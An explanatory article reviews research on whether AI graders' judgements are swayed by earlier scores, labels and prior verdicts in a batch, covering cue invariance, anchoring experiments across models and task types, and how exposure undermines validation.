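# Are AI graders' judgements independent of scores and labels they have already seen?

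## What does it mean for an AI grader's judgement to be independent?

An LLM grader is a large language model used to assess a piece of work, such as a pupil's essay, a search result, a block of code or, very often, another language model's output. The practice, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge", spread because human marking is slow and costly. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), which catalogues thirteen ways such grading can mislead researchers, reports that Microsoft uses OpenAI's GPT models to judge how relevant web pages are to Bing searches. LLM graders also filter content, judge whether a draft needs another revision, and supply preference data for training new models.

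People who rely on AI graders' grades usually assume that each one is a fresh judgement of the work. That assumption is false if an earlier score influenced the grade, or if the grader had access to the label later used to check the grade.

### What goes into a grader and what comes out

A person sets up a grader by writing a prompt, the text the model receives as input, which normally contains instructions, the original question and the work to be graded. In pointwise scoring, the grader gives a response a score. One template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the grader write out its reasoning and then give a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A grader can also pick a label from a fixed set, such as "compliant" or "prohibited" for an advertising message. In pairwise comparison it receives two responses and picks the better one, and in listwise grading,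 as *JudgeStealer* (2026) defines it, it ranks a whole set from best to worst. A well-known pairwise prompt, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench and reprinted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), includes instructions to ignore the order and length of the responses and not to favour certain assistants' names. Its designers evidently expected irrelevant information to affect the verdict.

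Some prompts help the grader by including a reference answer, a good answer to compare the work with. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), eleven open models gave the higher score to the response that humans preferred in 67.8% of cases without a reference answer and 73.6% with one.

A reward model is another kind of grader, which developers make by training a language model further, typically on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, until it turns a question and a response directly into a number. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, call such models discriminative judges, and call models that write out their verdicts generative judges. Unlike a prompted grader, which takes its criteria from the prompt, a reward model takes them from its training data and usually gives no explanation. Reward models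 are mainly used in training, where their scores determine which outputs a learning algorithm reinforces, but the scores can also end up in another grader's input. For example, if a company saves each score in the same database record as the response, and then pastes whole records into an LLM grader's prompt, the grader will see the reward model's scores even though nobody intended it to.

### What a model call starts from

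A language model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input into output. Whatever the model can state without looking it up comes from its weights. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for lay users, calls this knowledge "parametric memory" and describes it as a side effect of learning to predict text; "parametric knowledge" is the more neutral name. The context window, which Anthropic compares to working memory, is all the text the model can refer to while it produces a response, including the response itself. In current flagship Claude models, it can hold up to a million tokens (pieces of words), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

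Developers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. In a plain call, the model uses only its weights and the text of the request. The call does not change the weights, and its context window does not carry over to the next call. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless, so a developer who wants a conversation has to send the full history with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each text request as "independent and stateless".

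"Independent" there refers only to what carries over between requests by default, which is narrower than what it means for a grade. A developer can still include an earlier score in a stateless request. Anthropic notes that earlier turns under the model's name may come from elsewhere, so a developer can even present another system's score as the grader's own previous verdict. Both companies also offer ways to continue a conversation without resending it, and a grading product built on these features may retain earlier scores even though a plain call does not.

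### Three routes of exposure

Exposure is any way in which a score, label or hint about an item can reach the grader. Saying that a grader has "seen" a label means that it was exposed to the label, and does not imply that the grader remembers it. A score can reach the grader through the model's weights, through text that someone supplied, or through text that the system fetched.

The first is training. For example, an examination board might publish a set of essays with their marks, a developer might train a language model on web data that includes them, and a school might later test the model as a grader on the same essays. The model's weights may retain some trace of the marks. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test items or their labels in training data. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) thought it likely that language models had trained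 on at least parts of two standard collections of news summaries, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, so as a precaution they assembled 1,000 new summaries for their own experiments. They did not measure the contamination.

The most obvious way for an earlier score or label to reach an AI grader is in the text of its prompt. For example, a teacher who wants a second mark for an essay might paste it in with the first marker's "62/100" still at the bottom. Automated systems can do the same. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) lists three forms this takes: a tag on a revised draft that records its previous score, a label passed down from an earlier processing stage, and the result of a model's earlier self-evaluation.

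The last way a grader can see an earlier score is through tools or stored notes. A grader with web search might look up an essay question and find a page showing the same essay with its mark. An assistant with a memory feature might store a note that a certain pupil's essays earn a B, which the software later inserts ahead of the pupil's new essay. Anthropic describes this mechanism for Claude, whose notes from one conversation are inserted at the start of the next. Such text enters the context window just as pasted text does, but the person who wrote the grading prompt did not put it there, so inspecting the prompt template will not reveal it.

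### A formal definition

Tapwal and colleagues give independence a precise form, which they call cue invariance. Let $X$ be the evidence: the work itself and whatever else the grader is supposed to use. Let $C$ be a cue, meaning information in the prompt that has no bearing on the quality of the work but might move the grade, and let $G$ be the grade. The grader is cue-invariant if

$$\Pr(G \mid X, C) = \Pr(G \mid X).$$

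A grader's judgement is independent of a cue, such as a score or label it has already seen, if changing the cue doesn't change the probability of any grade for the same work. The definition uses probabilities because a language model can give different grades for the same prompt. Suppose a grader gives an essay a 4 in 70% of runs and a 3 in the other 30%. Someone adds the line "previous score: 2" to the prompt, and the next grade is a 3. That single result doesn't show that the line influenced the grader, which sometimes gave a 3 without it. But if, over many runs with the line, the grader gives a 4 in only 40% and a 3 in 60%, the line has influenced it.

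Independence has to be conditional on $X$ because two markers who have never met will still give correlated marks when they respond to the same essays. A correlation between a new grade and an old score is therefore not evidence that the old score influenced the new grade. Testing for influence requires changing the cue while keeping the essay the same.

Kapetanovic and colleagues treat independence as the hypothesis that the mean score is the same whether the prompt contains no history, a notice that the work is a revision, or both that notice and an earlier score. This is weaker than requiring the same distribution of scores. A difference in means would show influence, but an earlier score could also change the grades without changing their mean. For example, if it turned an even mixture of 3s and 5s into all 4s, every grade would change but the mean would stay at 4.

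Zhou and colleagues set a stricter standard, in which a verdict should depend only on how well each response does its task. A grader that favours long answers fails this standard but can still be cue-invariant, because length is part of the answer rather than leaked information. Cue invariance covers one kind of fault, and Tapwal and colleagues themselves present it as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations.

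Whether a judgement is independent then depends on what counts as $X$. Marking criteria and reference answers both count. The grading prompt in *TruthRL* (2025), a paper on training models to be truthful, includes the instruction "Take it as granted that the Ground Truth is always correct." If the grader were given a different reference answer, its grade should change. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also lists worked examples with their correct labels among the legitimate aids. Those labels belong to other items and show the grader how to apply the standard. If the item being graded were among the examples, its label would be a leak.

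A claim that 90% of people believe the second response is better, which Zhou and colleagues insert in some of their test prompts, is a cue. An earlier mark is harder to classify. A competent marker's score carries real information about an essay, so a grader that uses it may be more accurate. But if the purpose of the new grade is to check the old one, the old one has to count as a cue. Whoever sets up the grading should therefore use the purpose of the grade to decide what belongs in $X$ before running any test.

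### Independence is neither accuracy nor consistency

A grader can be independent and still be wrong. Kapetanovic and colleagues had 441 items from a messaging company's compliance system, each with a human label. The company's original classifier, a small Llama model, had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly. When GPT-4.1 (2025) graded the items without the classifier's labels in its prompt, it was right on 76.26% of the first group and 21.62% of the second. Overall, it was right on about 215 of the 441 items, or 49%, which is no better than the classifier it was meant to check.

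GPT-4.1 also gave the same wrong label as the classifier on 65.77% of the items the classifier had got wrong, without seeing the classifier's labels. Cue invariance does not rule this out. Two graders may misread the same ambiguous message, or may have learned the same misconception in training, and their agreement will then look like confirmation. "Independent" under this definition means only that one verdict did not influence the other, so their mistakes may still be related.

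Consistency does not establish independence either. Test-retest reliability measures how closely a grader agrees with itself when it assesses the same items again, so a grader that always chose the first response would score perfectly. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 LLM graders. Each pair of responses appeared in both orders, so a grader unaffected by position would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had test-retest reliabilities of at least 0.95, but their rates of choosing one position were 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from 50%. Some newer and larger graders were much less affected by position, including Claude Opus 4.6, whose rate was 0.4 points away.

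An influence can make a grader more consistent, so a test of consistency alone can favour the influenced grader. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on a piece of creative writing that they had picked because an earlier score had a strong effect there. Without an earlier score in the prompt, the probability that GPT-4.1's score began with a 5 was 0.926, and the probability that it began with a 4 was 0.074. When the prompt contained an earlier, lower score, the probability of a 4 was 1.000 to three decimal places.

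### Why exposure spoils a check

Organisations usually validate a grader by comparing it with people. As *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes, evaluators collect several human ratings for each item, combine them into a single "gold" label, or reference label, and take high agreement with these labels as a sign that the grader is good. Agreement is evidence of skill only if the grader worked out its answer from the item. A program that only copied the reference labels would reach 100% agreement, so the agreement figure alone cannot show whether a grader is excellent or just copying.

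BM25 is an old web search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. Dietz and colleagues note that if researchers defined BM25's top ten documents as the relevant ones, BM25 would achieve perfect precision, and no one would accept the result. The same circular reasoning is easier to overlook with LLM graders. The team took the search systems entered in a 2024 competition, reordered their results with an LLM grader called Umbrela, and then had Umbrela score the outcome. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a scale that ends at 1. With human relevance labels, the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72. Umbrela's scores were not independent because its own judgements had already shaped the results it was scoring. The reordering did improve the results by human standards, so the fault lay in reusing Umbrela to measure the improvement.

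The reference labels can also be flawed. Dietz and colleagues warn of a rubber-stamp effect, in which human assessors approve an LLM's suggested labels without much scrutiny. The "human" labels then come from an LLM, so a similar LLM's agreement with them means little. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues more generally that if a crude predictor that reads only the surface form of the text agrees with a set of labels as well as humans do, a grader's agreement with those labels is "uninformative at any magnitude". Studying the grader more closely cannot fix this, because the problem is in the labels.

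The other common use of an independent grade is as a second opinion, to catch errors. When GPT-4.1 graded the 222 items that the classifier had mislabelled, it corrected 21.62% of them without any cue, and 11.26% when the prompt presented the wrong label as a previous result. That prompt also mentioned a revision and an attempt number, so the label may not account for the whole drop.

Suppose GPT-4.1 had copied the label it was shown on 48% of the items and judged the rest as if it had seen no label. Corrections would have fallen by the observed amount, and the wrong label would have survived in about 82% of cases, close to the actual 81.53%. The same assumption fails on the 219 items that the classifier had got right, where the researchers planted a wrong label. Copying at that rate would have cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to about 40%, but it fell only to 68.49%. On this evidence, the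 influence of an earlier verdict varies across items, and it was strongest where the grader was already inclined to make the same mistake without seeing the label.

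## How far does an earlier score in the prompt move a new grade?

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested eight AI graders and found that a low earlier score in the prompt lowered the average new grade by 0.01 to 0.71 points on a 0-to-5 scale, depending on the model. There is less evidence on high scores, correct scores and newer models, and much of it comes from studies done for other purposes.

### Eight graders and twenty texts

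The researchers set 20 tasks, five each in summarising, reviewing code, creative writing and answering factual questions. GPT-5.2, which they did not use as a grader, wrote one answer to each. They asked it for work that was "competent but not exceptional", checked every answer, and had it rewrite any that were uniformly excellent or poor. All eight graders then scored the same 20 answers under three kinds of prompt, so differences in the work can't explain why scores differ between prompts.

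The first prompt contained only the task, the answer and the marking criteria. The second added a notice that the answer was a revision. The third kept that notice and added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "prior score" that the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. A score of 4 or more counted as a pass, so every prior score was a fail. This imitates a workflow in which a draft goes back for revision only if it fails. The random scores carried no information about the answers, but the prompt presented them as genuine and the graders could not tell that they weren't.

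Each grader scored each answer 100 times per prompt at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words). Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score. With so many repeats, the averages for these 20 answers are precise, but they may not hold for other answers, so the researchers calculated their margins of error from the variation between tasks.

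The table compares the third prompt, with the full record, to the first, with none.

| Grader | Average change in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
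| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to just below 0 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to just below 0 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, though those for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B only barely do. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's interval is wide because its shift varied widely from task to task. Its scores also varied more than other graders' to begin with. Relative to the spread of each grader's own scores, Llama-3.2-3B shifted the most, by 0.71 standard deviations compared with Claude's 0.44, although it moved only about a third as many points as Claude.

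The effect on pass rates depends on how many answers have scores close to the pass mark. DeepSeek-R1's average score fell nearly four times as far as Gemma-2-9B's, but Gemma's pass rate fell further. The rises for the two larger Llama models may be due to chance.

In a real revision loop, a draft could keep failing even after the writer fixes its faults, because the failing score stays in the record and makes a second failure more likely. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave about 22 fewer passes per 100 gradings when the record was present.

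The smallest Llama model's grades moved much more than those of the two larger ones, but the two biggest shifts came from commercial models, Claude and GPT-4.1, so neither size nor price predicts which graders are affected. Temperature made no clear difference.

The effect varied by type of task. Averaged over the eight graders, the record lowered scores by 0.28 points in creative writing, 0.32 in summarising and 0.34 in factual answers, but by only 0.05 in code review, where the graders also differed most from one another. With five texts of each type, this is only weak evidence that code review is less affected.

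Many answers scored close to 5 without any record, so their scores had little room to move except downwards. This does not fully explain the effect. The researchers also looked at the 60 combinations of grader and task in which the average score without a record was at least 3 and below 4.5. The record lowered the score in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was −0.23.

It is less clear which part of the record moved the scores. The full record generally lowered them more than the revision notice did, but it also contained an attempt number and had a different layout. The researchers did not run a control prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the prior score, which they acknowledge would have helped to separate these influences. The figures in the table therefore measure the effect of the whole record, and how much of that effect came from the prior score is unknown.

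### Does it matter how low the earlier score was?

In psychology, "anchoring" is the pull of a judgement towards a number seen beforehand. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who had just watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 guessed 25%, and people who had watched it stop at 65 guessed 45%. If AI graders behave the same way, an earlier score of 1 should lower a grade more than an earlier score of 3.9 would.

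Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 with one piece of creative writing. A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. GPT-4.1's interface can return these probabilities, so the researchers could see how likely each digit was to begin the score. This is more sensitive than looking only at the printed score, because a probability can change a good deal before the printed digit does.

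They ran 100 calls with no record, 100 with the revision notice, and 100 with the full record at each of four prior scores: 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. The shift described earlier, from a probable 5 to a near-certain 4, was almost the same for all four prior scores. Scores can have decimals, so one that begins with a 4 may be anything from 4.0 to 4.9. The average score was 5.00 with no record, 4.80 with the notice alone and 4.36 with the full record. The notice therefore accounts for about a third of the drop, which was too small to make the text fail.

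On this text, the presence of the record affected GPT-4.1's grade, but the number in it made hardly any difference. This may be because all four numbers were below the pass mark, so each indicated that an earlier version had failed. The experiment included no prior scores above the pass mark, so it could not test this explanation.

The result does not carry over to other tasks. The researchers deliberately picked a strong case, where the score dropped by 0.64 points, well above GPT-4.1's average drop of 0.41. When they repeated the probe on three Llama models, only the smallest showed anything similar, scoring 0.12 points lower on average. The other two barely changed, so their scores may have stayed flat across different prior scores only because the record had no effect on them.

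In the same paper, the size of the prior score made a large difference to GPT-4.1's grades on a summarising task, though it had made none on the other text. With the same four prior scores, the grade rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the prior score, as anchoring would predict. It was nearly 0.8 points higher with a prior score of 3.9 than with one of 1.0. The average grade fell from 4.25 without a record to 3.82 with one, which took it below the pass mark. The researchers were using this text to test a warning and a step-by-step prompt, neither of which reduced the drop.

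### Verdicts that people had already checked

Nobody knows the right grade for a piece of creative writing, so a lower grade is not necessarily less accurate. The messaging company's compliance data allow a firmer conclusion about accuracy, because every message has a human label. GPT-4.1 was the only grader in this part of the study.

The company's classifier had mislabelled 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of them, but only 25 when its prompt included the full record. With only the revision notice in the prompt, it corrected 51, so the notice alone evidently didn't reduce corrections here.

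For the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers planted one of the two wrong labels at random. Of the 167 verdicts that GPT-4.1 had got right without the planted label, 17 (10.2%) changed to match it, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 15%.

The planted label probably caused most of this. The published percentages imply that GPT-4.1's wrong verdicts matching the planted label rose from 25 to 41, while its verdicts for the other wrong label rose only from 27 to 28. A revision notice or an attempt number doesn't indicate which wrong label to choose, so neither could have produced such a lopsided increase. The company data are therefore more informative on this point than the main experiment, where the effect of the score is mixed with that of the rest of the record. However, they come from one company and one grader, and the rates may well differ elsewhere.

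### High scores

Every prior score in the main experiment was a fail, so the experiment cannot show whether a high score would raise a grade. Some evidence comes from a mistake that Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in their own work, *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*. They had AI models describe short animations of moving triangles. Three LLM graders then scored, from 0 to 5, how far each description attributed intentions to the triangles.

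An audit showed that the grading prompt had included an expected score, taken from the average for human viewers. The expected score was "4–5" for animations in which one triangle tricks or persuades the other. The team removed that line and had the same graders score the same descriptions again. The average for these animations fell from 2.46 to 2.31 in one version of the test and from 2.33 to 2.25 in the other, and the medians did not change.

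A high expected score had therefore raised the grades by about a tenth of a point. That is much less than the drop for GPT-4.1 or Claude 4.5 Sonnet in the experiment with failing scores, but the expected score described what people typically say about an animation, whereas a prior score is a judgement of the same answer that the grader is scoring.

Effects are much stronger when the prompt states a number as a fact. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages in which human annotators had marked three to seven language errors each. One prompt stated an error count that was two above the true number, and another stated a count that was two below it.

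When the number of errors given in the prompt changed by four, the number that GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported changed by 3.3 to 3.7 on average. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt gave the number as six, GPT-4o reported the same error and invented five more.

A model that reports six errors after the prompt states that there are exactly six may be following instructions instead of anchoring on the number, and Yang does not claim to have separated the two. The two Gemini models in the study changed their counts by only 0.1 to 0.2, but they reported too few errors under every prompt, so their stability may reflect a general tendency to underreport rather than resistance to the cue.

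Some cues do not move a grade in the direction they suggest. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) reports an experiment in which graders rated short factual answers with and without the views of six named people. The six all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong one, or were evenly split.

On one set of questions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when all six people were right and lower ratings when all six were wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B did the reverse. An answer may look weaker beside six good ones, but this is only a guess because the analysis did not account for whether the answer agreed with the six. Although opinions are a different kind of cue from scores, the result is a reason to test each grader separately, because opposite effects can cancel out when averaged across graders.

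### Correct scores

If the earlier score is right, following it should make the new grade more accurate. Preiss and Yang (2026) tested this in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* with 98 health research papers that specialists had scored from 1 to 4. Three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Falcon3-10B and Llama-3.1-405B, reviewed the papers with and without the specialists' rounded average score in the prompt. Including the score raised agreement with the specialists in all seven set-ups, by 6 to 20 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-405B, agreement rose from 64% to 84%.

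When Preiss and Yang showed the models each score from 1 to 4 in turn, the final score matched the one shown in 31.9% of cases. A grader that ignored the number shown would match it 25% of the time, because whatever score it gave would equal exactly one of the four. The effect of the earlier score looks weak against that baseline.

Most of the specialists' scores were close to 3, so a correct cue may often have required only a small adjustment. This could explain how a weak pull can raise agreement by up to 20 points. By contrast, the run through all four numbers included 1s and 2s for papers that no specialist would have scored so low.

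Chance also played a part in the changes, at least for the smallest model. In the set-up that the researchers analysed most closely, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 294 reviews without a supplied score, and 150 of them disagreed with the specialists. With the correct score in the prompt, 69 of those 150 came to agree. But overall agreement rose only from 49% to 55%, so about 51 reviews that had agreed no longer did, despite the correct score. Some of the 69 improvements were probably random too.

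A correct cue can also make a grader's numbers more accurate without improving its judgement. When Yang's prompt stated the true number of errors, a measure of how well GPT-5.4's counts matched the true ones rose from 0.58 to 0.99 (out of 1). But the model still mostly pointed to the wrong errors, and a measure of whether it had found the right ones stayed at about 0.20.

Correct scores for other pieces of work had a similar effect. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models on 55 essay scripts. Adding examples that people had marked cut the models' combined average error by about three-quarters. The models had been marking too low, and the examples brought their marks into the human range. But the correlation between the models' ranking of the essays and the human ranking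 still stayed close to zero. The human markers ranked the essays very inconsistently, so there may have been little reliable order to find.

### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues with the same design, and newer models are now available. A repeat would be worthwhile even on the same models, because the main results rest on a single wording of the record. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combines nine models with different personas, anchor distances, ways of delivering the number, questions and rules for outliers into 2,430 versions of one anchoring test, to show that such choices can lead to conflicting conclusions.

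The closest evidence from models of mid to late 2026 concerns labels on other cases. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy, a customer's request and three past cases with their recorded decisions. In one example, a customer wants a refund for a game because an update removed its co-op mode. The policy guarantees a refund only for less than two hours of play, and the customer has played for three, so the decision is discretionary.

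DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in none of six tries when the prompt included three similar past cases marked "DENY", and in six of six when the same cases were marked "APPROVE".

On 65 requests that the researchers selected because DeepSeek was undecided about them, changing the three labels raised approval by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna. On a second set of requests, under policies written for the study, Claude Haiku 5.5's approvals rose by 31 points. The labels also affected decisions that were not close calls. Without any past cases, Luna had decided 45 of the 65 requests the same way in all six tries, and the labels still moved its approvals on those requests by 27 points.

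These are large effects, but most of them depend on past cases that were near-copies of the request. When Yao and colleagues used near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect on DeepSeek fell from 43 points to 9. A label attached to the request itself might have an even stronger effect, but they did not test one. Unlike a random prior score, a past decision on a similar case is also partly legitimate guidance.

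*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that longer reasoning did not reduce anchoring in seven models. Of the biases it tested, anchoring was the only one that moved all seven in the same direction as people. The study used general estimation questions, not grading, but it suggests that longer reasoning would not solve the problem for AI graders either.

### Scores from reward models

No published experiment appears to have measured how seeing a reward model's score affects a grader. Researchers sometimes deliberately show graders the scores given by other language models. In *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a strict grader and a lenient one see each other's last score and reasons before revising their own. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a prompt that includes a model's score for a different response, to give the grader a sense of the scale.

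A reward model's score could have a different effect from either of these. It often has no fixed range, so a grader that finds "reward: 1.7" in a record can't determine whether that is good or bad. The grader might ignore the number, or it might read it as 1.7 out of 5, which would make a good response look like a failing one.

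## Do grades drift when many items are marked in one conversation?

An AI grader can be influenced by its verdicts on other pieces of work as well as by an earlier score for the piece it is grading. This can happen in batch grading, where many items share one conversation or one request. Batching saves money because the marking instructions are sent once for the whole batch, or because the provider charges less for text it has already processed. But when the model grades the twentieth essay, its context window also contains the first nineteen and their verdicts. Unless the task is to rank the essays against each other, those verdicts are a cue that provides no information about the twentieth essay's quality.

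Experiments show that batching changes grades, especially on borderline items. The direction of the change is harder to establish.

### Twelve models with a history of verdicts

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested twelve models on three yes/no questions: whether a piece of code is ready for use, whether a forum comment is appropriate, and whether a meal is a healthy choice. Each question had 21 test items, seven clearly good, seven borderline and seven clearly bad.

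The models judged each item in a fresh conversation and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier exchanges, each containing another item of the same kind and a verdict on it. The earlier verdicts were 90% "no" in one version, 90% "yes" in another, and evenly split in a third. Each combination ran ten times, and the experiment took 84,088 calls.

In the main experiment, the experimenter supplied the earlier verdicts, although the paper describes the models as following their own earlier pattern. Temkit wrote the items, and a program assembled the histories from them, always with the correct verdict. This gives good control over what each model sees, but only a smaller test, described below, used the models' own verdicts.

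For each item, Temkit calculated a bias score:

$$B = \Pr(r \mid \text{history}) - \Pr(r \mid \text{fresh})$$

Here $r$ is the more common answer in the history, or "no" if the history is evenly split. Suppose a model answers "no" (the comment is inappropriate) in 6 of 10 fresh runs, and in 8 of 10 runs after a history of mostly "no". The score is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, a shift of 20 percentage points towards the history. If the model answered "no" in 4 of the 10 later runs instead, the score would be −0.2, a shift away from the history.

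### How much the verdicts changed

The average bias score was −0.054, or about five percentage points. Temkit also reports an effect size of $d = -0.17$, meaning that the average was 0.17 standard deviations below zero, which is small by the usual conventions. The 95% interval for $d$, which accounts for the same 63 items recurring in the data, runs from −0.21 to −0.13.

A more practical measure is how often the majority answer over ten runs differed from the majority answer in fresh conversations. This happened in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. The rate was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Some of these differences must be due to chance, but probably not many, because the models gave their majority answer in about 97% of fresh runs.

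Answers moved most on items where the model had been inconsistent across fresh conversations. The effect size was −0.36 where its earlier answers had been close to evenly split, and −0.15 where they had all been the same. This inconsistency predicted the shift better than Temkit's labels did. In 79% of the cases he had labelled borderline, the model had given the same answer in every fresh conversation.

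Larger models from the same company usually moved less. GPT-5.2's effect size was half that of GPT-4.1 Nano, and Claude Opus 4.6's was slightly smaller than Claude Haiku 4.5's. Google's larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, moved more than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but daily limits left Temkit with only 990 calls for Pro and 1,470 for Flash, compared with 8,190 for most of the other models.

### Which way they changed

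The definition of the bias score implies that a negative score after a history of mostly "no" means "no" became less common. However, the paper's text describes the negative average as a push towards "no", and its abstract states that models shift towards the prevailing verdict in the conversation. The table converts the published averages to a single scale.

| Earlier verdicts | Average bias score | Answer counted | Change in "yes" answers (percentage points) |
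|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −0.113 | "no" | +11.3 |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | "no" | +10.1 |
| 90% "yes" | +0.053 | "yes" | +5.3 |

On this reading, all three histories made "yes" more likely, by about nine points on average. The overall figure of five points is lower because it averages scores whose signs mean opposite things.

Other results in the paper support this reading. For example, GPT-4.1 Nano called the comment "This product is a total waste of money. I want my refund NOW" inappropriate in all ten fresh runs. After ten exchanges with mostly "no" verdicts, it called the same comment appropriate in all ten runs. The paper gives the bias score as −1.

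The code items provide a stronger check. In fresh conversations, the average probability of an answer beginning with "Yes" was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B. Both figures rose after histories of either kind. With 50 evenly split verdicts in the history, the two models' bias scores on these items were −0.30 and −0.45. These scores can't mean that the models moved 30 or 45 points towards "no", because their probabilities of "Yes" were only 0.13 and 0.14 to begin with.

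If this reading is right, a grader that has just seen ten rejected pieces of code becomes more likely to pass the eleventh, the opposite of what the abstract suggests. Temkit has published the raw responses, so a recount could show whether the reading is correct.

The paper's finding that negative histories have a stronger effect holds either way, because it depends on the size of each shift regardless of sign. The average shift was 16.9 points after mostly "no" and 11.1 after mostly "yes", a ratio of 1.52. To test whether the word "no" or the idea of rejection was responsible, Temkit asked two models "Should this code be rejected?" instead, so that "no" meant approval. With 21 items per model, the test was too small to tell.

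A control experiment showed that the earlier verdicts mattered more than the length of the conversation. When 50 factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France, replaced the 50 evenly split verdicts, GPT-4.1 Nano's score on the code items was −0.05 instead of −0.30, and Llama's was −0.18 instead of −0.45. For these two models, having made earlier judgements seems to have mattered more than what those judgements were. Kapetanovic and colleagues found something similar on one piece of creative writing, where GPT-4.1's grade dropped when the prompt contained an earlier score but hardly depended on what that score was.

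### Five verdicts or fifty

On average, fifty earlier verdicts had no more influence than five, and the correlation between the length of the history and the bias score was −0.001. The models therefore do not seem to learn the effect gradually from accumulating examples. A single exchange might be enough to produce it, but the shortest history had five.

The more sensitive data on probabilities show an exception. On the code items, Llama 3.2 3B's probability of "Yes" was higher after 50 exchanges than after 5. The increase was 0.04 when the exchanges were mostly "no" and 0.13 when they were mostly "yes".

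Temkit also tested whether the position of the biased verdicts matters. Two models saw 50 exchanges, of which five were biased towards "no" and the other 45 were evenly split. The average score was −0.36 when the five came at the start, −0.39 when they came at the end and −0.38 when they came at intervals throughout. The paper concludes that five biased verdicts anywhere in a conversation are enough to shift the scores.

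The five biased verdicts may simply have had no effect of their own, in which case moving them around could not have made a difference. In the control experiment, fully balanced histories of the same length gave the same two models scores of −0.30 and −0.45 on the same kind of items, an average of about −0.38.

### When the earlier verdicts are the model's own

In the smaller test, GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3.5 4B each judged all 21 items on a topic in one conversation, so each answer came after the model's own earlier answers. This is much closer to how a company would grade a batch.

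In one version, the good items came first, then the borderline ones, then the bad ones. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% two-thirds of the way through, exactly where the bad items began. A grader with no drift would also have started rejecting them there, as Temkit acknowledges in an appendix. Compared with fresh conversations, the average bias score in this version was only −0.015, which is within the range of chance.

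When good and bad items alternated, "no" answers did not increase along the conversation, so the paper recommends mixing the order. But the average score was −0.116, further from the fresh answers than in the sorted version. Opposite shifts can cancel out in an average, so this doesn't prove that sorting is better. It does show that verdicts in a batch can differ from those the same model would give one at a time, even when there is no trend from beginning to end.

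### How firm are these figures?

About 7% of the responses contained no clear yes or no. Most came from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, which often answered that it depends. These responses were more common in fresh conversations (9.7%) than after a history (6.3% to 7.4%), so leaving them out could distort the comparison. Temkit recalculated the effect size twice, filling in the missing answers first to shrink the effect as far as possible (−0.03) and then to enlarge it as far as possible (−0.32). Neither extreme is likely, but the size of the effect is much less certain than the narrow interval around −0.17 suggests.

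The results also depended on the program that read the answers. Its first version recognised "no" more readily than "yes", and correcting this changed 1,643 responses from "no" to "yes".

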